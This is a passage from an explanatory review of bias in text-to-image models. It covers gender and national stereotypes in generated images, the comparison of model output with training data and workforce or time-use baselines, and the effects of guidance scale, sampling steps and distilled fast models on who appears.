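The models drew more men than women overall, and most of the scenes that broke this pattern were stereotypically feminine. Women appeared with babies, pets and clothes, and men with machines, vehicles and heavy work. The models also followed gender stereotypes in drawing more women with flutes and violins than with drums and guitars, but men outnumbered women across musical instruments as a whole.

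The researchers separately analyzed 105 household chores, sorted into 14 groups. Women were the majority in seven groups, all involving cleaning or tidying, from 56% for sweeping to 68% for laundry. They were 15% of the people mowing lawns and 5% of those doing other outdoor work. The main analysis grouped the prompts differently and found 3% for mowing, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

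The skew toward women for cleaning is milder than in an earlier study. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "a person cleaning" in 2022, it produced only feminine faces. In the newer models, women averaged 56% for cleaning and vacuuming.

Another 139 activities, in 20 groups, concerned money and paid work. Women were clearly in the majority only in teaching (63%), work with animals (62%) and writing (59%). They were 34% of the people in ordinary work scenes and 24% of those in scenes about money in general, including "worrying about money and time".

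Girrbach and colleagues could compare the pictures with the American workforce for 365 of the jobs. Depending on the model, the pictures exaggerated the male majority in 79 to 88% of mostly male jobs and the female majority in 41 to 63% of mostly female ones. This fits Contreras's study of commercial models, which found a general male skew and some amplification.

### Judging chores without a workforce

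Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender stereotypes but acknowledge that they can show this numerically only for jobs. They treat amplification in other scenes as a hypothesis because they know of no equivalent statistics. Such statistics do exist for many chores and pastimes. Many countries run time-use surveys, in which people record what they did during a day, and the results show how men and women divide these activities.

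The table shows what a survey would have to find for the pictures to be accurate, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population.

| Activity | Women in the pictures | Division of time that would match |
|---|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% | Women do 7.3 times as much as men |
| Laundry | 68% | Women do 2.1 times as much as men |
| Watering the lawn | 46% | Men do 1.2 times as much as women |
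| Watching television | 13% | Men do 6.7 times as much as women |
| Computer games | 9% | Men do 10 times as much as women |

The pictures probably exaggerate a real difference in how much television men and women watch. Girrbach and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which young men spent more time on television and computer games than young women, but men probably don't watch nearly seven times as much television as women in any country. Women may well do at least twice as much laundry as men, in which case the pictures of laundry are about right or even understate the gap.

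The result also depends on which survey figure an auditor uses. Suppose that 30% of women and 15% of men do laundry on a given day. Women are then two thirds of the people doing laundry, almost the same share as in the pictures. But if those women spend twice as long on it as the men, they account for 80% of the time, and the pictures show too few women. A picture shows a single moment, so the share of time is probably the better baseline.

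Girrbach and colleagues instead compared the chores with a 1989 study by Scott Coltrane, which lists chores as typically women's, typically men's or shared. The gender skews in the images mostly matched the study in direction. However, Coltrane lists vacuuming as shared, while the Stable Diffusion models drew mostly women doing it. He lists watering the lawn as men's work, but the pictures were close to even. This comparison can show whether a skew is in the expected direction, but not whether it is too large.

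Real-world baselines are even harder to find for places and objects. A survey could in principle count who uses car parks, but no real population corresponds to "a person and a pillow". The only baseline left is an even split, so nobody can test whether the images amplify a real-world imbalance.

### Traits, clothes and backgrounds

Personality traits have the same problem, since nobody can count the world's intelligent people. In an early study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) examined which people DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 drew for such traits. They first generated 50 pictures with each system from the plain prompt "person". DALL·E 2 drew 70% men, while Stable Diffusion drew 66% women, so leading systems already had opposite gender defaults, as GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini would in 2026. In each set, at least 70% of the people looked white.

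They then tried 63 traits. They report results only for DALL·E 2, because more than half of Stable Diffusion's pictures for some traits didn't show people. Fourteen traits, including "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive", produced only men. Women made up at least half of the people for only five traits: "sensitive", "affectionate", "harmonious", "supportive" and "warm".

This pattern seems to fit the old stereotype of competent men and warm women only in part, because the traits that produced only men also include "gullible", "egoistic" and "dogmatic". DALL·E 2 drew mostly men even when the prompt named no trait, so the five traits that reversed this default are better evidence of a stereotype than the fourteen that increased the share of men.

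Bianchi and colleagues found that descriptions could also affect the race of the people shown. Stable Diffusion's faces for "a poor person" and "a thug" had dark skin, while its faces for "an attractive person" were pale, often with blue eyes or long, straight hair.

Clothes and accessories can also change who appears. Li, Chang and Chen (2026), in *How Bias Binds*, studied 36 jobs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding phrases such as "wearing a pink hat". They devised a score that measures how much of a prompt's association with each gender comes from the added words. In "an assistant wearing a pink hat", "assistant" is the main word, and "pink" and "hat" are context words. For each gender k, word i gets a weight:

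wᵢ = exp((cos(cₘ, cᵢ) + cos(pₖ, cᵢ)) / τ)

Here cᵢ is the context word's embedding, cₘ is the main word's embedding, and pₖ is a typical embedding for the gender. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A context word therefore counts for more if it is close to both the job and the gender.

For each gender, the researchers divide the total weight of the context words by the total weight of all the words. They then measure how far each result is from 0.5, and the larger distance is the score. If the context words carry 70% of the weight for "woman" and 55% for "man", the score is 0.20. A high score means that either the job or the context dominates, but it doesn't show which gender the model will draw.

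For the assistant in the pink hat, "pink" was strongly associated with "woman" and "hat" with "man". The researchers tested which words led the model to draw the assistant as a woman by removing the part of a word's embedding that pointed towards "woman" and generating the picture again. When they did this to all of "an assistant" or all of "a pink hat", the model drew a man. Changing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Changing both phrases together produced a picture of a hat with nobody wearing it.

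Across larger sets of pictures, adding accessories sometimes increased the gender imbalance and sometimes reduced it. On a scale where 0 is an even split, a scarf raised the imbalance among assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase reduced it among secretaries. The average across jobs was 0.69 both with and without added objects, so they didn't increase the imbalance overall. CLIP labelled the people's gender and may treat a scarf as a sign of a woman, which would inflate the scarf's effect.

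Backgrounds seem to matter less than clothing once the prompt names a job. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four open models to make 66,240 pictures of 92 roles, each in related and unrelated scenes. Dancers were women in 98 to 100% of the pictures, depending on the model, and mechanics were men in 94 to 100%. These rates barely changed when the scene had nothing to do with the job. But the researchers chose these examples because they were so stable, and the scene might matter more for jobs with a more even gender balance.

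When the prompt names no job, places can affect the gender of the person in the image, as the gap between schools and car-related places in Girrbach and colleagues' results shows. But other details can matter more. In two examples from *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), the words "pink" and "child" and the act of reading made the person more likely to be a woman, while the place did not.

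### Whose weddings and kitchens

A scene can have a default country as well as a default gender. Naik and Nushi generated 250 images of each everyday situation, such as "a wedding", without naming a country, and another 250 of the same situation in each of 12 countries. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of each set and measured the distance between the average for the unnamed country and the average for each named one. In the selected results below, a smaller number means the scene with no country named looked more like that country's.

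| Scene | System | USA | Germany | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | DALL·E 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Wedding | Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Birthday party | DALL·E 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Birthday party | Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Classroom | DALL·E 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Classroom | Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

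Across situations, the country closest to the plain version was most often Germany for DALL·E 2 and the United States for Stable Diffusion. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were most often the furthest away. By this measure, though, DALL·E 2's birthday parties looked more Nigerian than American. A small distance can also mean the model ignored the country. Stable Diffusion's shopping malls were within 0.04 of the plain version for all 12 countries, which may mean it drew nearly the same mall each time.

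Bianchi and colleagues did a similar test with household objects, comparing images from plain prompts with versions set in North America, Asia and Africa. The North American version was the closest match for 99% of the plain-prompt front doors and 96% of the kitchens. Most of the world's front doors and kitchens are outside North America, which gives a rough baseline for this test. But Europe wasn't among the options, so the test can't distinguish an American default from a broadly Western one.

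The pattern persists in newer models. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open generators on subjects such as houses, food and brides in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Pictures from prompts that named no country were most similar to the American ones, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of pictures. China and Korea also scored 0.89.

The result was consistent across models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image, so a developer's location doesn't determine the default. This test didn't include a European country either. In Naik and Nushi's study, images of scenes with no country named were often as close to the images for Germany as to those for the United States, so "Western" is a safer description of the default than "American".

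Bianchi and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion's images of a "happy couple" always showed what appeared to be a man and a woman. Its images of a "happy family" followed the same pattern, as did DALL·E 2's first page of results. The researchers argue that such pictures treat straight relationships as the norm and alienate everyone else.

The absence of same-sex couples from a small set of generated pictures is a reasonable concern about representation, but it isn't evidence of amplification. If 2% of couples in a population are same-sex, a model that matched that rate would still draw none in a set of 100 pictures about 13% of the time. A study would need several hundred pictures, and a rule for recognising same-sex couples by sight, to show that a model leaves them out more often than chance would explain.

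### When the prompt names a nationality

Naming a nationality in a prompt can change much more of the image than the person. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of an American man with his car and got a shiny new car. When they asked for an Ethiopian man with his car, the car was in poor condition, although the prompt didn't mention money. They show two random pictures for each prompt, so the example doesn't establish how often this happens.

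More specific instructions didn't always help. When asked for "an African man and his mansion", Stable Diffusion drew a simple or broken-down house. When the prompt described the man as wealthy, he appeared in a suit, but the house stayed much the same. A Google image search found a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, so suitable pictures existed on the web. DALL·E 2 also drew shabbier houses for an African man than for an American one, but when both men were in the same picture, the house was in good condition.

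Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) tested national stereotypes more systematically in *ViSAGe*. They started with a published list of stereotypes and had three annotators, of Asian, European and North American origin, judge which attributes a picture could show. All three agreed that a picture could show 385 of the 1,994 attributes, including "sombrero" and "poor" but not "kind". The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities, from prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality.

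For each picture, annotators marked the attributes they saw from a list of stereotypes for its nationality and an equal number of randomly chosen attributes. Stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones on average, and 27 times as likely for Nigerians. When "poor" was an option for a picture of a Bangladeshi person, annotators chose it about half of the time.

The ratio shows that stereotypes appear, but not that the model exaggerates them. Even an accurate set of pictures would score above 1 if a stereotype had some basis in fact, because random attributes rarely fit anyone. Some entries, such as dark skin for Sudanese people, describe ordinary appearance. Testing for exaggeration would require knowing, for example, how many Bangladeshis look poor in photographs, which no official survey records. The ratio is also unstable when random attributes are rare.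 It was infinite for Swedes and Danes, even though their pictures were among the least offensive, based on ratings of the stereotypes they contained.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing the model's pictures with each other. The researchers generated pictures of people of each nationality without a description, with a stereotyped description and with a non-stereotyped one. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the pictures made without a description were closer to the stereotyped set. The stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets were especially similar for nationalities from the global South, so the description changed the picture less. For example, pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" and "a poor Bangladeshi person" looked much alike, while rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. Jha and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but tested only this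 one, from 2022.

Users can try to correct a picture with an editing model, which takes an image and an instruction, but this can make the picture worse. *Exposing Blindspots* tested five of these models by telling each to make a picture represent a subject in a given country, then repeating the instruction on the result, for five rounds in all. Over the rounds, an automatic score for how well the picture matched the prompt stayed level or rose slightly, while raters from those countries gave sharply lower scores for quality and cultural accuracy.

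The editors often relied on superficial signals such as flags and colour changes. When the researchers asked two of the editors to restyle a whole scene for a country in Africa or Asia, the people in it often kept their original appearance. Scenes restyled for countries other than the United States also tended to become drawings or paintings, while those restyled for the United States still looked like photographs.

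## Whether models exaggerate their training data

In one comparison, women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10% of the engineers in the images it generated. This is surprising because developers train a model to reproduce its data, so its pictures should match that data fairly closely.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared a model's images with its training data and asked why it would exaggerate the data it was built to imitate. They concluded that most of the exaggeration comes from comparing short prompts with much more detailed training captions. Other researchers have studied what happens after training, mainly the effect of the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt.

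### Sixty-two jobs

Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 jobs, from mostly male ones such as engineer to mostly female ones such as receptionist. They studied versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion captioned images. For each job they ran four prompts, asking for a photo of the worker's face, a portrait, a photo of the worker smiling and a photo of the worker at work. They generated 500 images per prompt, or 124,000 from each version.

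To find matching training images, the researchers searched LAION's captions for the name of each job and took 500 results at random. CLIP then labelled the people in both sets as men or women. They kept an image only if it showed a single face and CLIP's confidence in the label was at least 90%.

They calculated amplification for each job and prompt as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Each half of the formula measures the distance from an even split, so A is positive when the generated pictures are more lopsided. For engineers, A is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A job that went from 80% women to 95% would also score 15.

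The formula does not account for direction. A job that went from 55% women to 30% would also score 20 − 5 = 15, even though the model had reversed the imbalance, so the researchers excluded jobs where the majority changed. The average is also a poor test for a general male skew, because such a skew raises the score in mostly male jobs and lowers it in mostly female ones.

Across jobs and prompts, amplification averaged 12.57 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12.07 in version 1.5. By these figures, the model exaggerates its training data considerably.

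### Captions that mention gender

The engineer result depends on which captions go into the comparison. In an earlier version of their paper, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) split the training images of engineers by whether the caption gave a gender. Women were 40% of the engineers when it did and 10% when it didn't. The overall figure of 25% implies that about half of the captions gave a gender.

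A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so it most closely matches training captions that don't mention gender either. Compared with the images under those captions, amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0, because the model drew women as often as they appeared in those images.

The gap between the two groups arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job, which is another example of markedness. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics gave a gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of mechanics, 200 of them women. At those rates, 64 of the women and 560 of the men would have captions that don't mention gender. A model that learned "mechanic" from those captions would draw 10% women, and an auditor who compared its pictures with all 1,000 photographs would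 report 10 percentage points of amplification.

Across the jobs, nearly 60% of captions gave a gender. Captions were more likely to specify that someone was a woman in jobs where women were rarer, with a correlation of −0.46. The researchers also treated first names as a sign of gender, using a program that probably works less well on non-Western names. Some captions they counted as neutral may therefore have indicated a gender.

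The same job title can also refer to different jobs in captions and prompts. Captions containing "president" described the heads of a cricket board, a local business association and a basketball team's operations. When prompted for "a president", Stable Diffusion tended to draw a head of state, often an American one. Captions containing "teacher" described guitar and percussion teachers, while the generated pictures showed classroom teachers.

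The researchers therefore looked for captions that resembled their prompts. They used a language model to turn every caption and prompt into an embedding, then took the 500 captions closest to each prompt. "President" now brought up official portraits of American presidents, and "teacher" brought up people in classrooms. The table shows the average amplification in version 1.4, in percentage points, for each way of choosing the captions.

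| Training captions used | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Those that give no gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Those most like the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Most like the prompt, with no gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

Using both corrections removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Seshadri and colleagues then eliminated the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

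The close match in that last figure was almost guaranteed, because most of the captions gave a gender and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. Captions that gave no gender are a better test, and the average for those was 2.05 points. Most individual jobs also stayed close to their training figures, so the low averages don't seem to come from large errors cancelling out. Rewording the captions gave similar results, so the model wasn't just recalling captions it had memorised.

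### What the captions leave unexplained

Even with the best-matched captions, the "portrait" prompt showed almost nine points of amplification. The remaining amplification was small enough to be chance for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" or "at work". Some captions hint at gender in ways that a search for gendered words and names would miss, such as by mentioning a beard. Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder may also add its own skew, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this against CLIP's training data.

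It is hard to give a single amplification figure even for one job, because results depend on how the prompt is worded. Women made up 9% of the attorneys in images generated from "a portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% of those generated from "a photo of an attorney at work". Depending on which prompt they used, an auditor who tried only one could conclude that the model strongly favours male attorneys or that it favours female ones.

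The choice of training images is also open to dispute. Searching captions for job titles misses photographs whose captions don't mention the job. Seshadri and colleagues point to an earlier study that did find amplification when it chose LAION images by how closely they matched the prompt, regardless of their captions.

This explanation doesn't make the pictures more acceptable to the people who request them. Someone who types "engineer" gets one woman in ten whether the model exaggerated its data or copied the captions that give no gender. A quarter of the engineers in the training photographs were women, a much higher share than the model produces from a plain prompt. The finding is more useful to developers, who can change the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to look more like the prompts people type.

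*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that a simple linear formula, based on how often men and women appear alongside particular words in the data, predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The same data disproportionately link men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, with crime, so even a model that copied its data exactly would learn harmful associations.

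But a model can amplify a bias even when the bias is predictable from its training data. Suppose a model's pictures were always one and a half times as far from an even gender split as its data. A job with 40% women in the data would have 35% in the pictures, and one with 30% would have 20%. Every result would be predictable from the data, even though the model exaggerated every imbalance.

### Models without prompts

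One way to avoid the problem with captions is to study models that don't use text. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures alone and had them generate images with no prompt or guidance. They trained one set on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and another on DeepFashion, more than 800,000 pictures of clothes.

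The researchers generated 10,000 pictures from each model and used one classifier to label both these pictures and a set of real photographs held back from training. They then measured how much the share of images with each trait, such as glasses, differed between the two sets. Using the same classifier helps because many of its mistakes affect both sets equally.

The differences were small. For celebrity traits with a fairly clear boundary, such as glasses, hats and being male, the lowest average was 0.71 percentage points. For traits that come in degrees, such as being young, smiling or attractive, it was 3.25 points. The clothing models gave similar results, at 0.98 and 4.73 points.

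Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger differences partly to the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores faces from 0 to 100 for youth and labels those above 50 "young". If 6% of faces score between 49 and 50, a generator that makes every face look one point younger will raise the share labelled young by six percentage points. For glasses, if only 0.2% of faces score that close to the cutoff, a one-point shift will hardly change the share. A large change in how many faces are labelled with a trait such as youth may therefore reflect a barely visible change in the images.

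In this setting, basic training to generate images kept the balance between clear-cut groups close to that of the data, so it is less likely that diffusion models inevitably exaggerate whatever they learn. But a smaller diffusion model had larger shifts. So did BigGAN, from an older family of generators, even though it scored about as well as the large diffusion model on a standard measure of image quality. The study also counted shifts in either direction, so its averages measure inaccuracy in general, not just exaggeration. Celebrity portraits are also far more uniform than billions of pictures from the web.

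### How guidance magnifies a skew

Most text-to-image models use guidance, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is what the prompt contributes, and the guidance scale, w, multiplies it. At w = 1, the system follows the estimate made with the prompt. At w = 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it goes 7.5 times as far from the empty-prompt estimate.

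In theory, this makes the system draw pictures with probability

p_w(x|y) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w

Here x is a picture and y is the prompt. p(x) is how likely the model is to produce the picture without a prompt, p(y|x) is how well the picture fits the prompt, and ∝ means "proportional to". Raising the fit to the power w makes the best-matching pictures more likely, so results are usually clearer and closer to the request. If the model has learned that pictures of men fit "engineer" slightly better than pictures of women, guidance magnifies that difference too.

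An imbalance can grow quickly as w rises. Suppose, as an idealised case, that all men fit the prompt as well as one another, that the same is true of all women, and that the model draws equal numbers of each without a prompt. If a job comes out 60% men at w = 1, men must fit the prompt 1.5 times as well as women (60/40). At w = 3, the model draws 1.5³, or about 3.4, men for every woman, which is 77% men. At w = 7.5, it draws about 21 men for every woman, or 95% men.

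The result also depends on the people a model draws without a prompt. Suppose that 60% of them are women, so there are two men for every three women. If a job prompt produces equal numbers of men and women at w = 1, it must multiply the ratio of men to women by 1.5. At w = 3, the ratio becomes 2/3 × 1.5³ = 2.25, so 69% of the people drawn for that job are men. The table extends both cases.

| Men at w = 1 | Even without a prompt: w = 3 | Even without a prompt: w = 7.5 | 60% women without a prompt: w = 3 | 60% women without a prompt: w = 7.5 |
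|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| 60% | 77% | 95% | 88% | 99.7% |

In this idealised case, guidance pushes each job's balance away from the model's unprompted balance, which need not be 50%. A job that starts at the unprompted balance stays there.

Real shifts are smaller than the idealised formula predicts, because images of men vary in how well they fit a prompt, as do images of women, and the step-by-step process only approximates the formula. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They asked each model for the face of a person in each of 33 jobs, at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the share of women in a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between w = 1 and w = 5. Over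 the same range, the idealised formula would move a job that starts at 60% men by 28 points.

### Separating the model from its settings

Kim and colleagues split the total bias into two parts. Model bias is the gap between a target, such as an even split, and the model's output at a reference guidance scale. Guidance bias is the change in output when the scale moves away from that reference. If the target is 50% women, and images of a job show 35% women at the reference scale of w = 1 and 20% at w = 4, the model bias is 15 percentage points too few women and the guidance bias at w = 4 is another 15.

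A small experiment with known training data gives the clearest evidence that guidance causes amplification. The researchers trained a model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with digits standing in for jobs and colours for genders. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the generated shares were within about two percentage points of the training data. They moved further away as the guidance scale rose, and about two thirds of the shift came between the two lowest settings.

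The researchers also tried a different form of guidance, steering the same digit model with separate classifiers. One classifier was trained on the original colours and the other on data with the colours reversed. The model's imbalances grew in opposite directions under the two classifiers, without any retraining of the model itself. Guidance can therefore counteract an imbalance in the data as well as exaggerate it.

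The tests of text-to-image models may understate the effect of guidance. In the digit experiment, guidance had most of its effect at low scales, but Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 only at scales of 2.5 and above, because picture quality suffers below that.

Guidance may also account for some of what Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain. Their low figures for captions used as prompts don't rule this out. A detailed caption can hint at a gender through clothes or hair, and guidance strengthens each caption's hint separately. If half the captions for a job hint at men and half at women, guidance can make each picture more predictable while the overall split stays even. Prompts that give only the job title don't vary in this way, so guidance pushes every picture in the same direction.

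### Why male majorities grow more

Guidance doesn't strengthen male and female majorities equally. Kim and colleagues tested four wordings for each of 25 jobs that have American workforce figures. Across the 100 combinations, they counted how often raising the guidance scale from low to high increased the share of the gender that holds the majority in the real workforce.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
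|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: how often men's share grew | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Mostly female jobs: how often women's share grew | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Mostly male jobs: average growth where it occurred | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female jobs: average growth where it occurred | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The percentages are based on 52 combinations for mostly male jobs and 48 for mostly female ones. For Stable Diffusion 3, the frequencies are 39 out of 52 and 34 out of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For FLUX.2, they are 50 out of 52 and 19 out of 48, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

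Kim and colleagues argue that guidance pushes jobs towards men because both models lean towards women when they have no prompt. Their evidence is the share of women above which guidance adds women instead of men. This should be about 50% if the models are balanced without a prompt, but it was 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. A job with 55% women at a low guidance scale would therefore tend to lose women as the scale rose.

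To test this, they altered the empty prompt so it leaned towards men. The turning points moved to 52% and 50%. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the turning point shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. This is good evidence for the explanation, though more than half of the gap in FLUX.2 remained.

Web collections usually contain more men than women, and neither company has released its training data, so outsiders don't know why these models would lean towards women. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced the data or the training process. If so, an attempt to add women may have left users with more men at the settings they normally choose. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION's mostly male images, the turning point was on the other side of 50%.

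Race doesn't follow such a simple pattern. Kim and colleagues raised the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 3 and sorted the people in its pictures into four racial groups. The largest group's share grew in pictures of authors but shrank in pictures of singers and scientists, and two groups' shares grew in pictures of photographers. The rule that guidance exaggerates the majority is therefore only a rough one, even for a single model.

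### A correction that leaves most of the skew

Kim and colleagues' remedy, StayFair, replaces the empty prompt with a slightly gendered one. If guidance raises the share of men in pictures of a job, StayFair uses a replacement that leans towards men, so that subtracting it no longer favours them. It searches for the right amount of lean for each prompt by comparing the pictures made at the lowest and highest guidance scales.

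In FLUX.2, StayFair reduced the average variation across scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points and hardly affected image quality scores. The pictures were still very unbalanced. At the worst scale, the average job went from 44.3 points away from an even split, or about 94% one gender, to 36.0 points away, or 86%. StayFair addresses guidance bias, and most of the remaining imbalance was model bias.

The correction also helped with two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had already tuned for gender balance at w = 7.5. When Kim and colleagues changed the scale, the balance drifted by an average of 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other. StayFair cut the drift to 7.6 and 9.4 points. A claim that a model is balanced may therefore hold only at the setting tested.

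Searching for a correction takes many pictures, so the researchers also tried estimating it from just ten pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3, on prompts not used for the estimate, this reduced the average variation from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. For race, StayFair reduced the variation in the same model from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

### The number of steps

Like guidance, the number of steps in which a model removes noise can change who appears in its images. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so women ranged from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Each share came from at least 673 pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

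The most heavily skewed images weren't noticeably better. With extra steps, the share of men among the lawyers generated for this prompt kept rising, while an automatic score predicting how much people would like the images rose at first and soon levelled off.

Because the researchers had no reliable training figure for lawyers, they also used data with a known imbalance. In one collection of handwritten digits, 90% had the background colour assigned to that digit. With few steps, the generated digits had the assigned colour less than 90% of the time, and with many steps, more than 90%. The same trained model could either reduce or exaggerate the imbalance. Guidance had a similar effect, with less imbalance than in the data at low settings and more at high ones. (Roos and colleagues count guidance from zero, so their w = 2 is w = 3 in the formula above.)

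They suspect that taking only a few large steps causes early errors that push some pictures away from the most common type. Later steps refine these pictures but don't change their type. Some samplers also add fresh noise as they go, which may give a picture more chances to move towards the common type.

These ideas don't yet fit all the results. With the digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but with the lawyers it mattered even when the sampler added none.

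Roos and colleagues suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model has learned, because it follows the equations most exactly. On that view, the 98.7% figure is the better guide to what the model had learned about lawyers, and settings with fewer steps hide some of the skew. The skew that users see still depends on the settings they use.

### Models retrained to be faster

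Many products use models that developers have retrained to finish a picture in about four steps instead of 30. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 such models with the slower ones they replace, mostly on the colours of objects. For example, a slow model and its fast replacement may both draw a convincing car but tend to use different colours when the prompt doesn't mention one.

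The researchers measured the distance between each model's colour choices and those of its original on a scale from 0 to 1, after subtracting roughly what chance would produce. The distance ranged from 0.054 for LCM to 0.303 for a version of NitroFusion. SDXL Turbo scored 0.254, meaning that about a quarter of its objects would have to change colour to match the original SDXL. The models did not all shift towards the same colours. SDXL Turbo drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while FLUX.1 schnell did the opposite. Naming a colour in the prompt removed 74 to 90% of the difference in the five models they tested this way.

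A smaller test covered people, with 64 pictures for each of 32 jobs. The baseline was the slower model that the fast one replaced, so a positive gender score means the fast model was more skewed. This comparison doesn't show whether either model exaggerates its training data. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. For skin tone, the table shows how much the mix of tones changed but not whether people became lighter or darker.

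| Fast model | Slower model | Change in gender skew | Change in skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | SDXL | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) |
| LCM | SDXL | 0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) |
| SDXL-Lightning | SDXL | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |
| SD1.5-LCM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) | Not reported |

Only Turbo clearly increased the gender skew. SD1.5-LCM reduced it slightly, and two of the others left it almost unchanged on average, though their intervals are wide enough to allow a modest change either way. Making a model faster therefore doesn't necessarily worsen its gender stereotypes. Yin and colleagues say these results don't establish a broad amplification of bias.

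Turbo's stronger skew, despite its few steps, does not necessarily contradict what Roos and colleagues found, because they changed the number of steps in a finished model, whereas Turbo's developers retrained the model. Turbo's colour choices were about equally far from SDXL's whether it took one, two or four steps, which suggests that the retraining matters more than the step count.

Turbo also runs with guidance switched off, so a high guidance scale can't have increased its skew. Some fast models may have absorbed the effects of guidance during retraining. The colours in one fast model, DMD2, had shifted in much the same direction as SDXL's do when someone raises its guidance scale. Turbo had instead become more likely to choose whichever colour was already the most common for an object, and Yin and colleagues didn't establish why.

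An audit of a slow model therefore can't replace an audit of its fast version, or vice versa. The figures from the study of surnames, places and jobs may not hold for the slower versions of the models it tested. Checks of image quality wouldn't reveal the difference. In Yin and colleagues' tests, changes in five common measures of quality and variety each explained less than 5% of the variation in how far the colours of individual objects shifted.

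## What developers do to change who appears

A developer can change the mix of people in generated images by choosing different training data, adjusting the trained model, intervening while the system makes a picture, or having software rewrite the user's prompt first. Changing the data means training the model again, while a rewriting instruction may be only a few lines of text.

### Choosing and captioning the data

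Even a filter not aimed at gender can change who appears. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures, about 5% of its collection. To check the effect, it trained one copy of GLIDE, another of its image models, on the full data and a second copy on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women and the second drew almost only men, according to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

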